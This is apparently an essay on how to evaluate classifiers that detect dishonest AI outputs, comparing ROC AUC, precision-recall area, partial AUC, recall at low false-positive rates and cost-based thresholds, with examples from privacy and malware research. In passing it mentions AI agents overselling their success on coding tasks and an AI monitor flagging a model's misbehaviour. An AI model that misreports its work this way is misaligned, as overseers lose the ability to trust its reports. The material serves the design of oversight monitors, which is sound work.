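PR area = 1 − (1 − π) · average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

The first line restates the chance that a positive outranks a negative. The second line follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the share of alarms that are false as (1 − π)·FPR(t) / F(t). Precision is 1 minus that share.

The ROC and PR areas are both averages over the positives, and both depend on how many negatives rank above each positive. A common argument for the PR area, that it concentrates on the positive class, therefore doesn't distinguish it from the ROC area. The difference is that the PR area divides by F(t), which is small at the top of the ranking and grows towards 1 at the bottom. A false positive near the top therefore lowers the PR area far more than one further down.

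For example, suppose a classifier ranks ten outputs, and the two dishonest ones are at ranks 2 and 6. Each is directly below an honest output, and McDermott and colleagues call such an adjacent pair a mistake. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a dishonest and an honest output, and the classifier correctly ranks the dishonest one higher in 11 of them.

| Ranks of the dishonest outputs | AUC | Average precision |
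| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 6 (original) | 0.6875 | 0.417 |
| 1 and 6 (upper mistake fixed) | 0.7500 | 0.667 |
| 2 and 5 (lower mistake fixed) | 0.7500 | 0.450 |

Either correction puts one more pair in the correct order, so either raises the AUC by 1/16, or 0.0625. The upper correction raises average precision by 0.25, and the lower one raises it by 0.033.

The second theorem generalises this. Fixing any adjacent mistake raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the PR area more if the mistake has a higher score.

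The part about the AUC holds without exception, but the part about the PR area does not, at least when researchers compute it as average precision. If the kth positive is at rank r, moving it up one place changes its precision from k/r to k/(r − 1). With P positives in all, average precision rises by

k / [r · (r − 1) · P]

The gain gets smaller as r grows but larger as k grows. With eight outputs and positives at ranks 5, 6 and 8, fixing the upper mistake adds 0.0167 and fixing the lower one adds 0.0179. The paper's proof accounts for losing one false positive but not for having one fewer item above the threshold.

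The theorem's ordering can reverse only where precision rises as the threshold drops, for instance because a block of honest outputs sits at the very top of the ranking. The ordering is right for a detector whose precision falls steadily, like the example detector.

The difference in weight can be very large. In the example detector, the last dishonest output above the threshold is at about rank 18 when the false-positive rate is 0.01%, and at about rank 1,049 when it is 1%. Moving the first of these outputs up past one honest output adds nearly 600 times as much to average precision as doing the same for the second. Each move adds one ten-millionth to the AUC.

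McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the ROC and PR areas should depend on the intended use and not on class imbalance. They seem right about use, but imbalance matters more than their conclusion suggests, because F(t) depends on the base rate. On a test set that is half dishonest, the example detector flags many dishonest outputs even at very strict thresholds, so F(t) varies much less along the ranking, and the ratio of nearly 600 shrinks to about 6. The PR area mildly favours the top of the ranking even on balanced data, and does so far more strongly when positives are rare.

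### Groups with different base rates

Their third theorem concerns fairness. Suppose the data contain two groups of people, and the classifier's scores are calibrated for one of them, so that, for example, 30% of its members with a score of 0.3 are positives. As the base rate in that group approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the correction that most increases the PR area lies entirely within the other group.

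The proof relies on a limit to how many high scores a calibrated classifier can give. In a group with base rate π, at most a share π/τ of items can score above τ. If one item in 10,000 is positive, at most 0.02% of the group can score above 0.5. Almost all the top-ranked items, and almost all the mistakes among them, therefore come from the group with more positives.

This theorem is weaker than it looks. In a test set of fixed size, the group with the lower base rate loses its positives as that rate approaches zero, and its negatives move to the bottom of the ranking. All remaining mistakes are then in the other group, so the correction that raises the AUC most is there too. The theorem alone therefore doesn't distinguish the AUC from the area under the precision-recall curve. McDermott and colleagues ran simulations to test the case that matters, where the base rate is low but not approaching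 zero.

They gave one group a base rate of 5% and the other 1%, with a starting AUC of about 0.85, and improved the scores step by step to raise either the overall AUC or the overall PR area. In one version, with 200 people per group, they fixed one mistake at each of 50 steps. In a more realistic version, with 100 per group, they shuffled nearby scores, kept the best of a few shuffles, and repeated this for 25 steps. Across 20 random datasets, raising the overall AUC improved both groups together. Raising the overall PR area favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the second version the other group's AUC fell. However, the samples are small. A group of 100 with a base rate of 1% has about one positive, so its AUC depends on where that person ranks.

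The tests on real data are less clear. McDermott and colleagues used four datasets, on income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and split each by sex and by race. They trained many models on each, with different weights on the two groups, and checked whether models with a high overall PR area tended to favour the group with more positives, then repeated the check for the overall AUC. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, the PR area favoured the group with more positives more strongly than the AUC did. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the ratio between the groups' base rates (p = 0.002).

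The largest of those ratios is about 2.8, between men and women in the income data, compared with 5 in the simulations. No group in any of the datasets has a base rate below 9%, and in the bar exam data most people are positives. So the direction of the effect has some support, but its size for rare events has not been tested on real data.

### A claim with few sources

McDermott and colleagues also traced how the preference for the PR area spread. They searched over 1.5 million papers, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to narrow them down, and read the results themselves. They found 424 papers claiming that the PR area is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that never make the claim. The most common misattribution was to Davis and Goadrich, cited for the claim by 144 papers. Davis and Goadrich recommended looking at the PR curve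 on skewed data. That recommendation does not extend to the area under the curve, because the area fixes in advance how much each region counts, whereas someone reading the curve can pick the region that matters.

Many bad citations show that people adopted a belief carelessly, but the belief could still be true, so the paper's replies to the usual arguments for it matter more. One argument is that the AUC is too optimistic for rare events because it comes out so high. McDermott and colleagues answer that how high a number is doesn't matter for comparing models, since anyone could lower the AUC by raising it to a power. Raising it to the 40th power, for example, would turn the example detector's 0.95 into 0.13, the same as its PR area, without changing how any two classifiers rank.

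That answer works for choosing between models, but the impression a number gives matters to someone deciding whether to use a classifier at all. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a real limitation of the AUC for communicating results.

### Is dishonesty a case for the PR area?

The paper's guidance is more permissive than its reputation suggests. It recommends the AUC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in early cancer screening, and when limited resources must be shared fairly among several groups. It recommends the PR area when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not at stake, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. It doesn't object to reporting both.

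Screening for dishonesty does not fit neatly into any of these. A missed lie could do serious harm, and for such cases they recommend the AUC, because they expect the threshold to be low and the mistakes worth fixing to be those at low scores. But a low threshold is practical only if the false alarms are manageable. To catch 95% of dishonest outputs, the example detector would have a false-positive rate of about 25%, flagging nearly 25,000 of the 99,900 honest ones. If people have to read the flagged outputs, the threshold will probably be high however harmful a miss is, and the mistakes worth fixing will be those at the top of the ranking.

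The AUC's equal weights can then mislead. Suppose an update to the detector moves one dishonest output past 10,000 honest ones, from around rank 50,000 to around rank 40,000. This adds 0.001 to the AUC, although no reviewer would see the output at either rank. Moving another dishonest output from around rank 1,000 to the top adds only a tenth as much, even though a reviewer would see that one.

When a low-compute classifier serves as a first filter and a stronger model checks what it flags, the classifier can flag a quarter of all outputs. Its purpose is to avoid missing dishonest ones, so the middle of the ranking matters more. The AUC's weights suit this use better than the PR area's do, although recall at the threshold in use would be a more direct measure than either.

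The fairness condition may also matter for honesty classifiers, though this is an inference, since McDermott and colleagues did not study them. The groups in their third theorem correspond most naturally to settings, such as coding tasks and medical questions, each with its own honest and dishonest outputs. If agents often oversell their success in coding tasks and rarely mislead anyone about medicine, a developer who picks the classifier with the highest overall PR area will probably be choosing mainly for performance on coding tasks. Kinds of dishonesty don't divide the honest outputs into groups, but a similar effect is likely, because the most common kind will supply most of the dishonest outputs near the top of the ranking.

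Switching to the AUC would not solve this. The AUC is an average over the positives, so each kind of dishonesty counts in proportion to how common it is. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks for mild misbehaviour over 200 times as often as for severe misbehaviour. Suppose mild dishonesty were likewise 200 times as common as severe dishonesty, and a detector had an AUC of 0.95 on the mild cases but did no better than guessing on the severe ones. Its overall AUC would still be 0.948.

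Separate figures for each kind and setting would reveal the failure. But a detector can rank outputs well within each setting and still score the honest outputs of one setting above the dishonest outputs of another. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a measure called xAUC for such disparities between groups.

### Replies and later guidance

The strongest endorsement since then comes from medical statistics. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 performance measures and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" for rare events. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the review in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Van Calster and colleagues criticise the PR area because it has no clear interpretation,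 varies with the base rate and does not directly consider true negatives, an omission they think is rarely acceptable in medicine. They consider four things essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. They also say that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful. The outcome in their worked example is not rare, since 49% of the patients had a malignant tumour, and the AUC of 0.91 and PR area of 0.89 hardly differ.

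Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, agree that the PR area lacks a clear theoretical justification, but they do not treat the AUC as a neutral alternative. The AUC measures how the model's scores would perform if they were perfectly calibrated, not how the actual scores perform. It also builds in an assumption about how often the classifier will raise an alarm, which may not match any real clinic. These points weaken McDermott and colleagues' case for the AUC as the default when the use is unknown, since giving every mistake the same weight is still a choice of weights.

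On the other side, Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derived the highest and lowest PR area that a classifier with a given AUC can have. The range can be wide even when the AUC is high, so on imbalanced data a good AUC does not guarantee a good PR area. This is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' theorems, since measures that weight mistakes differently cannot substitute for each other.

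*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a guide to choosing metrics, still repeats the claim that McDermott and colleagues set out to correct. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same claim and adds that abundant normal samples may dominate the AUC. The number of normal samples alone does not have this effect, since copying every negative 99 times leaves the AUC unchanged. The statement is closer to the truth when most of those samples are easy to classify, as in the example with 900,000 harmless outputs.

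Some researchers use the areas under both curves, for different purposes. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a screening model for a heart-rhythm disorder, with 471 negatives for every positive. Its developers choose between models by average precision, because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list, and report the AUC as a summary that does not depend on the base rate. This seems sensible, provided the test set's negatives resemble those the tool will be used on.

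Other papers find both the AUC and the PR area inadequate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, concludes that neither area by itself reflects the burden of false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) considers a user who wants the highest recall possible while keeping the share of alarms that are false within a set limit. The AUC does not control that share, and the PR area reverses the user's problem by fixing the recall and measuring how few of the alarms can be false. The paper proposes a measure that fixes the tolerable share first.

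## The case for measuring only at low false-positive rates

A third position also starts by fixing the tolerable level of false alarms, but keeps the ROC curve and measures only its left-hand edge. A detector of rare events has to run at a strict threshold, since a loose one would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. The middle and right of its ROC curve therefore describe thresholds that nobody will use. Recall at a low false-positive rate leaves out those thresholds and, like the AUC, does not depend on the base rate.

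The full AUC gives this edge almost no weight. False-positive rates below 1% take up one-hundredth of the graph's width, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. They contribute 0.0038 to the example detector's AUC. If the detector caught nothing at those rates and performed the same at every higher rate, its AUC would fall only from 0.950 to 0.946.

### Three detectors with the same AUC

In the example detector, the honest and dishonest scores have the same spread. Suppose instead that the dishonest scores have mean d and standard deviation s, while the honest scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the binormal model, which Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use for their simulations in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*. It gives

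AUC = Φ(d / √(1 + s²))

recall = Φ((d − z) / s)

where z is the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. With s at 0.5, 1 and 2, the AUC is 0.95 if d is 1.84, 2.33 and 3.68. The middle case is the example detector.

| Spread of dishonest scores | AUC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half (narrow) | 0.95 | 87% | 16% | 0.6% |
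| Equal | 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| Double (wide) | 0.95 | 88% | 75% | 62% |

The three detectors catch nearly the same number of dishonest outputs at a false-positive rate of 10%, but at 0.1% the wide detector catches about a hundred times as many as the narrow one.

The narrow detector gives every lie a moderately high score. These scores cluster around 1.84, well above the typical honest score, but few exceed the most extreme honest ones. The wide detector gives many lies scores that almost no honest output reaches, but it loses AUC on other lies, which score about the same as typical honest outputs.

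Real detectors differ in the same way. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) compares programs that classify files as harmless or malicious. On a test set of 200,000 files, a version of logistic regression had an AUC of 0.982 and a neural network had 0.975. Logistic regression was also more accurate overall. But at false-positive rates up to 0.1%, the area under its curve was zero, while the network's area corresponds to an average recall of about 41%. Antivirus products need a false-positive rate of 0.1% at most, so only the neural network was usable, despite its lower AUC.

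### Recall at a fixed rate, partial areas and logarithmic axes

The simplest measure of the left-hand edge of the ROC curve is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, defines recall at 1% as recall at the "most permissive threshold whose false-positive rate does not exceed 1%". McNeil and Hanley (1984) had already discussed this measure in a review of statistical methods for ROC curves, and showed how to put confidence limits around it.

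A single point on the curve can be unrepresentative, so some researchers prefer the partial AUC, the area under the curve from zero up to a limit β:

partial AUC = ∫₀^β TPR(u) du

where TPR(u) is the recall at a false-positive rate of u. Dividing by β gives the average recall over the range. It is also the probability that a random dishonest output scores above an honest one drawn from the highest-scoring share β of the honest outputs. With β at 1%, the detector has to beat the hundredth of honest outputs that look most like lies.

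The raw area is awkward to read, because a perfect detector scores only β and guessing scores β²/2. A rescaling by Donna McClish, a biostatistician, restores the familiar range:

rescaled partial AUC = ½ · [1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

*pROC*, which describes a software package for ROC analysis, notes that the result is 1 for a perfect curve and 0.5 for a useless one, whatever the region. For the three detectors and a limit of 1%, numerical integration gives:

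| Detector | Partial AUC | Average recall | Rescaled partial AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.0007 | 7% | 0.53 |
| Equal | 0.0038 | 38% | 0.69 |
| Wide | 0.0069 | 69% | 0.85 |

Papers need to state which version they report. scikit-learn's AUC function returns the rescaled version when the user sets a maximum false-positive rate, and a reader who mistakes 0.69 for an average recall would overestimate recall by a wide margin. The rescaled value can also make a detector look worse than it is. The narrow detector's 0.53 looks like guessing, but its average recall of 7% is about 15 times what guessing achieves over that range.

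The partial area under the ROC curve and the recall at a single false-positive rate can lead to different conclusions. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, compared readings of head scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) recount in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* that the two curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. Recall at a single rate is the more direct measure if a detector will run at that rate, while the partial area is more useful if the rate could be anywhere below a limit.

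Some users also require a minimum recall. The two-way partial AUC counts only the area where recall is above one bound and the false-positive rate is below another. As an example, Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's requirement that rapid COVID-19 tests have a recall above 80% and a false-positive rate below 3%. Of the three detectors here, only the wide one would meet that standard, with a recall of 82% at a false-positive rate of 3%.

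Neither number shows the shape of the curve, and an ordinary ROC graph squeezes the low false-positive rates that matter against its left edge. A logarithmic axis gives the same width to each tenfold change in the false-positive rate, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. It cannot show a rate of zero, so the graph has to start at some small positive rate, and the lowest rate a test set can measure depends on its size. Richardson and colleagues object to a related measure that takes the area under such a graph, because this dependence makes its values incomparable between datasets of different sizes.

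### How privacy researchers changed their measure

Research on membership-inference attacks is the clearest case of a field moving away from the AUC. Such an attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, say a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Records that were in the training data are called members, and they are the positives. Researchers used to judge attacks mostly by AUC or by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

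*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) challenged the use of accuracy to evaluate these attacks. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first reliably reveals that particular people are members.

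Carlini and colleagues then tested a simple attack that guesses a record is a member if the model fits it well. On a standard image dataset, its accuracy was about 60%, but its recall was zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images it was most confident were members, it was right 48% of the time. It was reliable only at identifying non-members. The images it rated least likely to be members were all non-members. An older attack with an accuracy of only 53.5% reached a recall of 2.2% at the same false-positive rate, and their new attack reached 8.4%.

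"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends drawing the full ROC curve with both axes logarithmic, and optionally reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The paper recommends this over precision and recall because the share of members (examples that were in the training data) in the population is often unknown.

Later papers adopted the recommendation. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a recent consensus on measuring recall at very low false-positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses this recall and the partial AUC as its primary measures, and includes the full AUC only for comparison with earlier work. In *ImpMIA* (2025), an existing method looked competitive on average-case measures, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01%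 its recall was 0.11%, compared with 2.76% for the paper's own attack.

Part of the argument is specific to privacy. An attack that exposes a few people with certainty has done harm, even if it misses nearly everyone else. Similarly, a detector that catches only 8% of lies but almost never flags an honest output is very useful for proving that a model ever lies. It is inadequate for a monitor meant to stop lies before they reach users, because it lets 92% of them through. Both uses need a low false-positive rate, but the monitor needs much higher recall.

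### Where to put the limit

Critics object that the limit is arbitrary, and the choice of limit does affect how the detectors rank. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the narrow detector has the highest recall of the three, 98% against 93% and 92%, but at 1% it has by far the lowest. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, also warn that comparisons of partial areas can depend strongly on the chosen range.

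But the limit doesn't have to be arbitrary, because it follows from the base rate and the precision that the user wants. Suppose precision must be at least p. The earlier formula for precision then rearranges to

FPR ≤ π·TPR·(1 − p) / ((1 − π)·p)

For a detector with 50% recall, the largest tolerable false-positive rates are:

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
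| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.51% | 0.056% |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.050% | 0.0056% |
| 0.01% | 0.045% | 0.0050% | 0.00056% |

Perfect recall would only double these limits, so a common limit of 1% is too loose for many rare events. If one output in a thousand is dishonest, even a detector that caught every dishonest output at a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 9%.

Recall falls as the threshold rises, so the detector may not still have 50% recall at these limits. To find the actual limit, a user has to follow the detector's own curve until the two sides of the formula agree. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the wide detector reaches 50% precision at a false-positive rate of about 0.06%, where it still catches 59% of dishonest outputs. The example detector has to operate at about 0.007%, where it catches 7%. The narrow detector's precision never rises above 1.7%,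 because beyond a certain point, raising the threshold removes its true alarms faster than its false ones.

Jebreel and colleagues use the same relation to criticise the consensus in their field. A low false-positive rate does not guarantee reliable accusations if members are rare, so they also require a precision of 95% when 10% of candidates are members, which means recall must be at least 171 times the false-positive rate. The attack by Carlini and colleagues fails this test on the image dataset described above. Its recall was 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84, which gives a precision of 90%. On a harder version of the dataset, its recall at the same false-positive rate was 27.6%, which gives a precision of 97% and passes.

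The base rate is often not known to within a factor of ten, so a single false-positive limit derived from it would be falsely precise. Reporting recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% covers most cases and lets readers apply the formula themselves. Richardson and colleagues likewise advise changing the limit only by orders of magnitude, unless the application clearly justifies another value, so that results from different papers remain comparable.

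### What the rest of the curve is for

A second objection is that these measures leave out most of the curve, including the part that matters when the detector is a first filter for a stronger model. To catch 95% of dishonest outputs, the narrow detector has to flag 15% of honest ones, the example detector 25% and the wide detector 35%. This ranking of the detectors is the reverse of the one at a 1% false-positive rate.

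*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports recall at a low false-positive rate for confident accusations. For screening, it adds a second measure, the share of negatives that the classifier clears while missing very few positives.

Parodi and colleagues also object on statistical grounds that a partial area uses less of the data, which makes a real difference between two detectors harder to establish. They compared two genes as markers of cancer in 30 ovarian tumours and 23 normal tissue samples. The full AUCs of 0.839 and 0.625 differed significantly (p = 0.027), but the partial areas for false-positive rates up to 20% did not (p = 0.141). They recommend comparing full areas if both curves have a regular, symmetric shape, like the example detector's curve. Among curves of that shape, one with a higher AUC is also higher at every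 false-positive rate.

That conclusion depends heavily on the condition that the curves have a regular shape. Parodi and colleagues check this with a test for departures from that shape, but with 53 samples such a test can easily miss one, and it is even less informative about the curve at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In another of their datasets, on a cancer of the lining of the lungs, one marker's curve failed the test, and the partial areas gave stronger evidence of a difference than the full areas (p < 0.001, against 0.043). Using the rest of the curve to gain statistical power is reasonable only if it predicts the left-hand edge, and for the narrow and wide detectors it doesn't.

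Carrington and colleagues want to keep the partial range but put back what they think it leaves out. The AUC is both the average recall over all false-positive rates and the average share of negatives cleared over all levels of recall. The partial AUC keeps only the first of these meanings. Their concordant partial AUC takes half of each:

concordant partial AUC = ½ ∫ TPR d(FPR) + ½ ∫ (1 − FPR) d(TPR)

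where both integrals run over the same stretch of the curve. If someone cuts the curve into pieces, the values for the pieces add up to the full AUC.

Switching from the partial AUC to its concordant version can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On breast cancer recurrence data, a neural network had a slightly larger partial AUC than a support vector machine over false-positive rates up to 33% (21.6% against 21.3%). The support vector machine had the larger concordant partial AUC (49.5% against 48.0%) and the larger area under the precision-recall curve.

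For rare events the new measure adds little, though. When the stretch starts at zero and ends at β, the definition simplifies to

concordant partial AUC = partial AUC + ½ · (1 − β) · TPR(β)

With β at 1%, the first term is at most 0.01, so the result is almost exactly half the recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the example detector, the result is 0.251 and half the recall is 0.250, so it is simpler to report the recall itself.

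### How many outputs a low rate needs

The most serious objection is practical: a small test set contains almost no evidence about a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%.

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n honest outputs. If its true false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995. So about 3,000 honest outputs without a false alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 outputs, and below 0.01% about 30,000. These figures assume independent outputs, so 3,000 answers to variations on a few dozen prompts give much weaker evidence.

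Even 3,000 is a minimum. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, well below the limit, would have only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on that many outputs. Estimating the rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the size of the test set times the desired rate should be at least 100. Applied to honest outputs, this rule requires 100,000 of them for a rate of 0.1% and gives an estimate accurate to within about 20%.

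Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculated how many harmless files are needed to estimate a false-positive rate to within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence. They found that it takes about a million for the rates that matter in their field, between 0.001% and 0.1%. Only the lowest rates in that range need so many files. By the same standard, roughly 15,000 are enough at 0.1%.

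Small test sets tend to make a detector look better than it is. With a true false-positive rate of 0.1% and 1,000 honest outputs, an evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. The estimated rate is right on average, but it is more often too low than too high. Evaluators make this worse when they try several detectors on the same small set and keep the one with the fewest false alarms.

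Some published figures rest on very little data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 3% for an attack scored on 116 labelled records, so the 1% limit allows at most one false positive. Carlini and colleagues' main example had 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of one record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, sensibly recommends reporting recall at 0.1% and 1% only when the evaluation is large enough to support it.

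Estimates of recall are also uncertain, especially when the test set has few positives. If a test set has 30 dishonest outputs and the detector catches 15, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 31% to 69%. With 1,000 dishonest outputs and 500 caught, the interval narrows to between 47% and 53%. Test sets with only 30 dishonest outputs are not unusual when someone has to find real lies and confirm them by hand.

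The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator sets the example detector's threshold so that it flags ten of 1,000 honest outputs. The true false-positive rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, with true recall correspondingly ranging from 40% to 59%.

Evaluators often choose the threshold on the test set itself, which guarantees the intended false-positive rate there and hides the fact that the rate may differ on new data. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies either did this or didn't say how they chose the threshold. In their experiments, choosing it on the test set changed the recall at a given false-positive rate by more than 30% in some cases. The honest procedure is to choose the threshold on separate validation data, apply it unchanged to the test set, and report the resulting recall and false-positive rate.

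One test used a collection of about 20 million files and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. A neural network had an actual false-positive rate of 0.097% and a recall of 94%. A set of decision-tree models exceeded the target, with a false-positive rate of 0.149% and a recall of 53%. The validation set held 2.5 million files, so chance is unlikely to explain an overshoot that large. The test files probably differed from the validation files.

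Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that starts with recall and subtracts the fraction by which the detector's false-positive rate exceeds its target. A detector with 90% recall and an actual false-positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, and −9.1 if it was 0.01%. The penalty is severe, but because it is included in the same number as recall, a reader will see that the detector missed its target.

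### When the "honest" outputs are not all honest

More data does not help if the labels are wrong. Let ε be the share of supposedly honest test outputs that are in fact dishonest, and suppose the detector flags them as often as it flags other dishonest outputs. Then

measured FPR = (1 − ε)·FPR + ε·TPR

The second term sets a minimum for the measured false-positive rate. With ε at 0.2% and recall at 50%, the measured rate is at least 0.1%, even if the detector never flags a truly honest output.

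The floor lowers reported recall most for the best detectors. Suppose 1% of the honest labels are wrong and the evaluator reports recall at a measured false-positive rate of 0.1%. A perfect detector reaches that rate once it has flagged a tenth of the lies mislabelled as honest. By then it has also flagged only a tenth of the correctly labelled lies, so its reported recall is 10%. The example detector is mediocre, but its recall falls from 22% to about 9%, which puts it almost level with the perfect one, even though a 1% label error rate would be good for most datasets. If only 0.1% of the honest labels are wrong, the perfect detector's reported recall is 100% and the example detector's is 20%.

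The label error rate has to be small compared with the false-positive rate being measured. This is hard to achieve for dishonesty, where labels often depend on a judgement about what the model believed. Berlin and Saxe propose freezing a malware detector for several months before testing it on newly seen files, partly to give the antivirus companies whose verdicts supply the labels time to catch up. For honesty classifiers, a more practical check is to reread the supposedly honest outputs with the highest scores, since any lies the detector flags there are wrongly counted as false positives. An evaluator who finds lies among them should remove them from the honest set without adding them to the dishonest one. Adding them would raise the measured recall, because the evaluator reread only outputs that the detector had scored highly.

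Rereading will also reveal honest outputs that score very high. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless office files, most of them from two commercial financial tools, whose large and complex macros behaved much like malicious ones. Some scored close to 100%, so a threshold high enough to classify them all as harmless would have done the same for almost every file. These are real false positives and belong in the measured rate. But if one business tool produces most of them, the rate will be much higher for customers who use that tool than for everyone else.

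## The case for a chosen threshold and its costs

Anyone who limits the false-positive rate to 1% or 0.1% has decided, usually without saying so, how many false alarms catching a lie is worth. Decision analysts would state that number first and work out the threshold from it. In their view, the area under a curve can't show whether a classifier is worth using, because that depends on how many errors of each kind it makes at its threshold and how much harm each error does. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* argues similarly that in medicine, recall and specificity don't show whether using a test would do more good than harm.

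### The cheapest point on the ROC curve

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost of running a classifier at one point of its ROC curve as

cost per output = π·(1 − TPR)·C_miss + (1 − π)·FPR·C_alarm

where C_miss is the cost of missing a dishonest output and C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold a little raises both rates. The extra recall saves π·ΔTPR·C_miss, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − π)·ΔFPR·C_alarm. It pays to keep lowering the threshold until these two amounts are equal, which happens where

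ΔTPR / ΔFPR = [(1 − π) / π] × [C_alarm / C_miss]

The best threshold is at the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals the ratio of negatives to positives multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. In Provost and Fawcett's example, there are five negatives for every positive, so the best slope is 5 if both errors cost the same and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. When positives are rare, the best slope is steeper, which on most curves means a point near the left edge. Expensive misses lower the best slope and move the point back to the right.

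Take the example detector, with its AUC of 0.95, at a base rate of one in a thousand, and suppose that a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms. The slope should be 999/100, or 9.99. For this detector the slope at threshold z is exp(d·z − d²/2), the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at that score. It equals 9.99 when z is 2.15, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.6%, a recall of 57% and a precision of 3.5%. The table counts costs in false alarms, for 100,000 outputs of which 100 are dishonest:

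| False-positive rate | False alarms | Missed lies | Total cost (nearest 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (flag nothing) | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 78 | 7,900 |
| 1% | 999 | 50 | 6,000 |
| 1.6% | 1,566 | 43 | 5,900 |
| 10% | 9,990 | 15 | 11,500 |
| 100% (flag everything) | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 |

At the threshold with the lowest total cost, more than 96% of the alarms are false, yet that cost is about 41% lower than with no detector. An output scoring exactly at the threshold has one chance in 101 of being dishonest, so reading it costs as much as it is expected to save. Outputs above the threshold are more likely to be dishonest, so reading them saves more than it costs on average. Low precision can therefore be acceptable when a review costs much less than a miss. It would not be acceptable if each alarm automatically blocked a user's work, because a false alarm would then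 cost far more than a few minutes of reading.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the relative weight of the two errors from a chosen threshold. Running this detector at a false-positive rate of 1% implies that a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, and running it at 0.1% implies that it is about 11 times as bad. A small error in this choice matters little, because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Running at 1% instead of 1.6% raises the loss by only 2%.

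### What the AUC assumes about costs

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, turned the slope rule against the AUC. The rule pairs each threshold with the cost ratio for which that threshold is best, so an average over thresholds is also an average over cost ratios. Suppose someone picks an output at random, sets the threshold at its score, and assumes whatever cost ratio makes that threshold the best one. With the two costs scaled to add up to 1, Hand showed that the average cost is

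2π(1 − π)·(1 − AUC)

Ranking classifiers by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by an average cost, but the mix of cost ratios in that average depends on each classifier's own scores. How bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm should depend on the problem, not on the detector. Hand likens comparing classifiers by AUC to measuring two people with rulers marked in different units.

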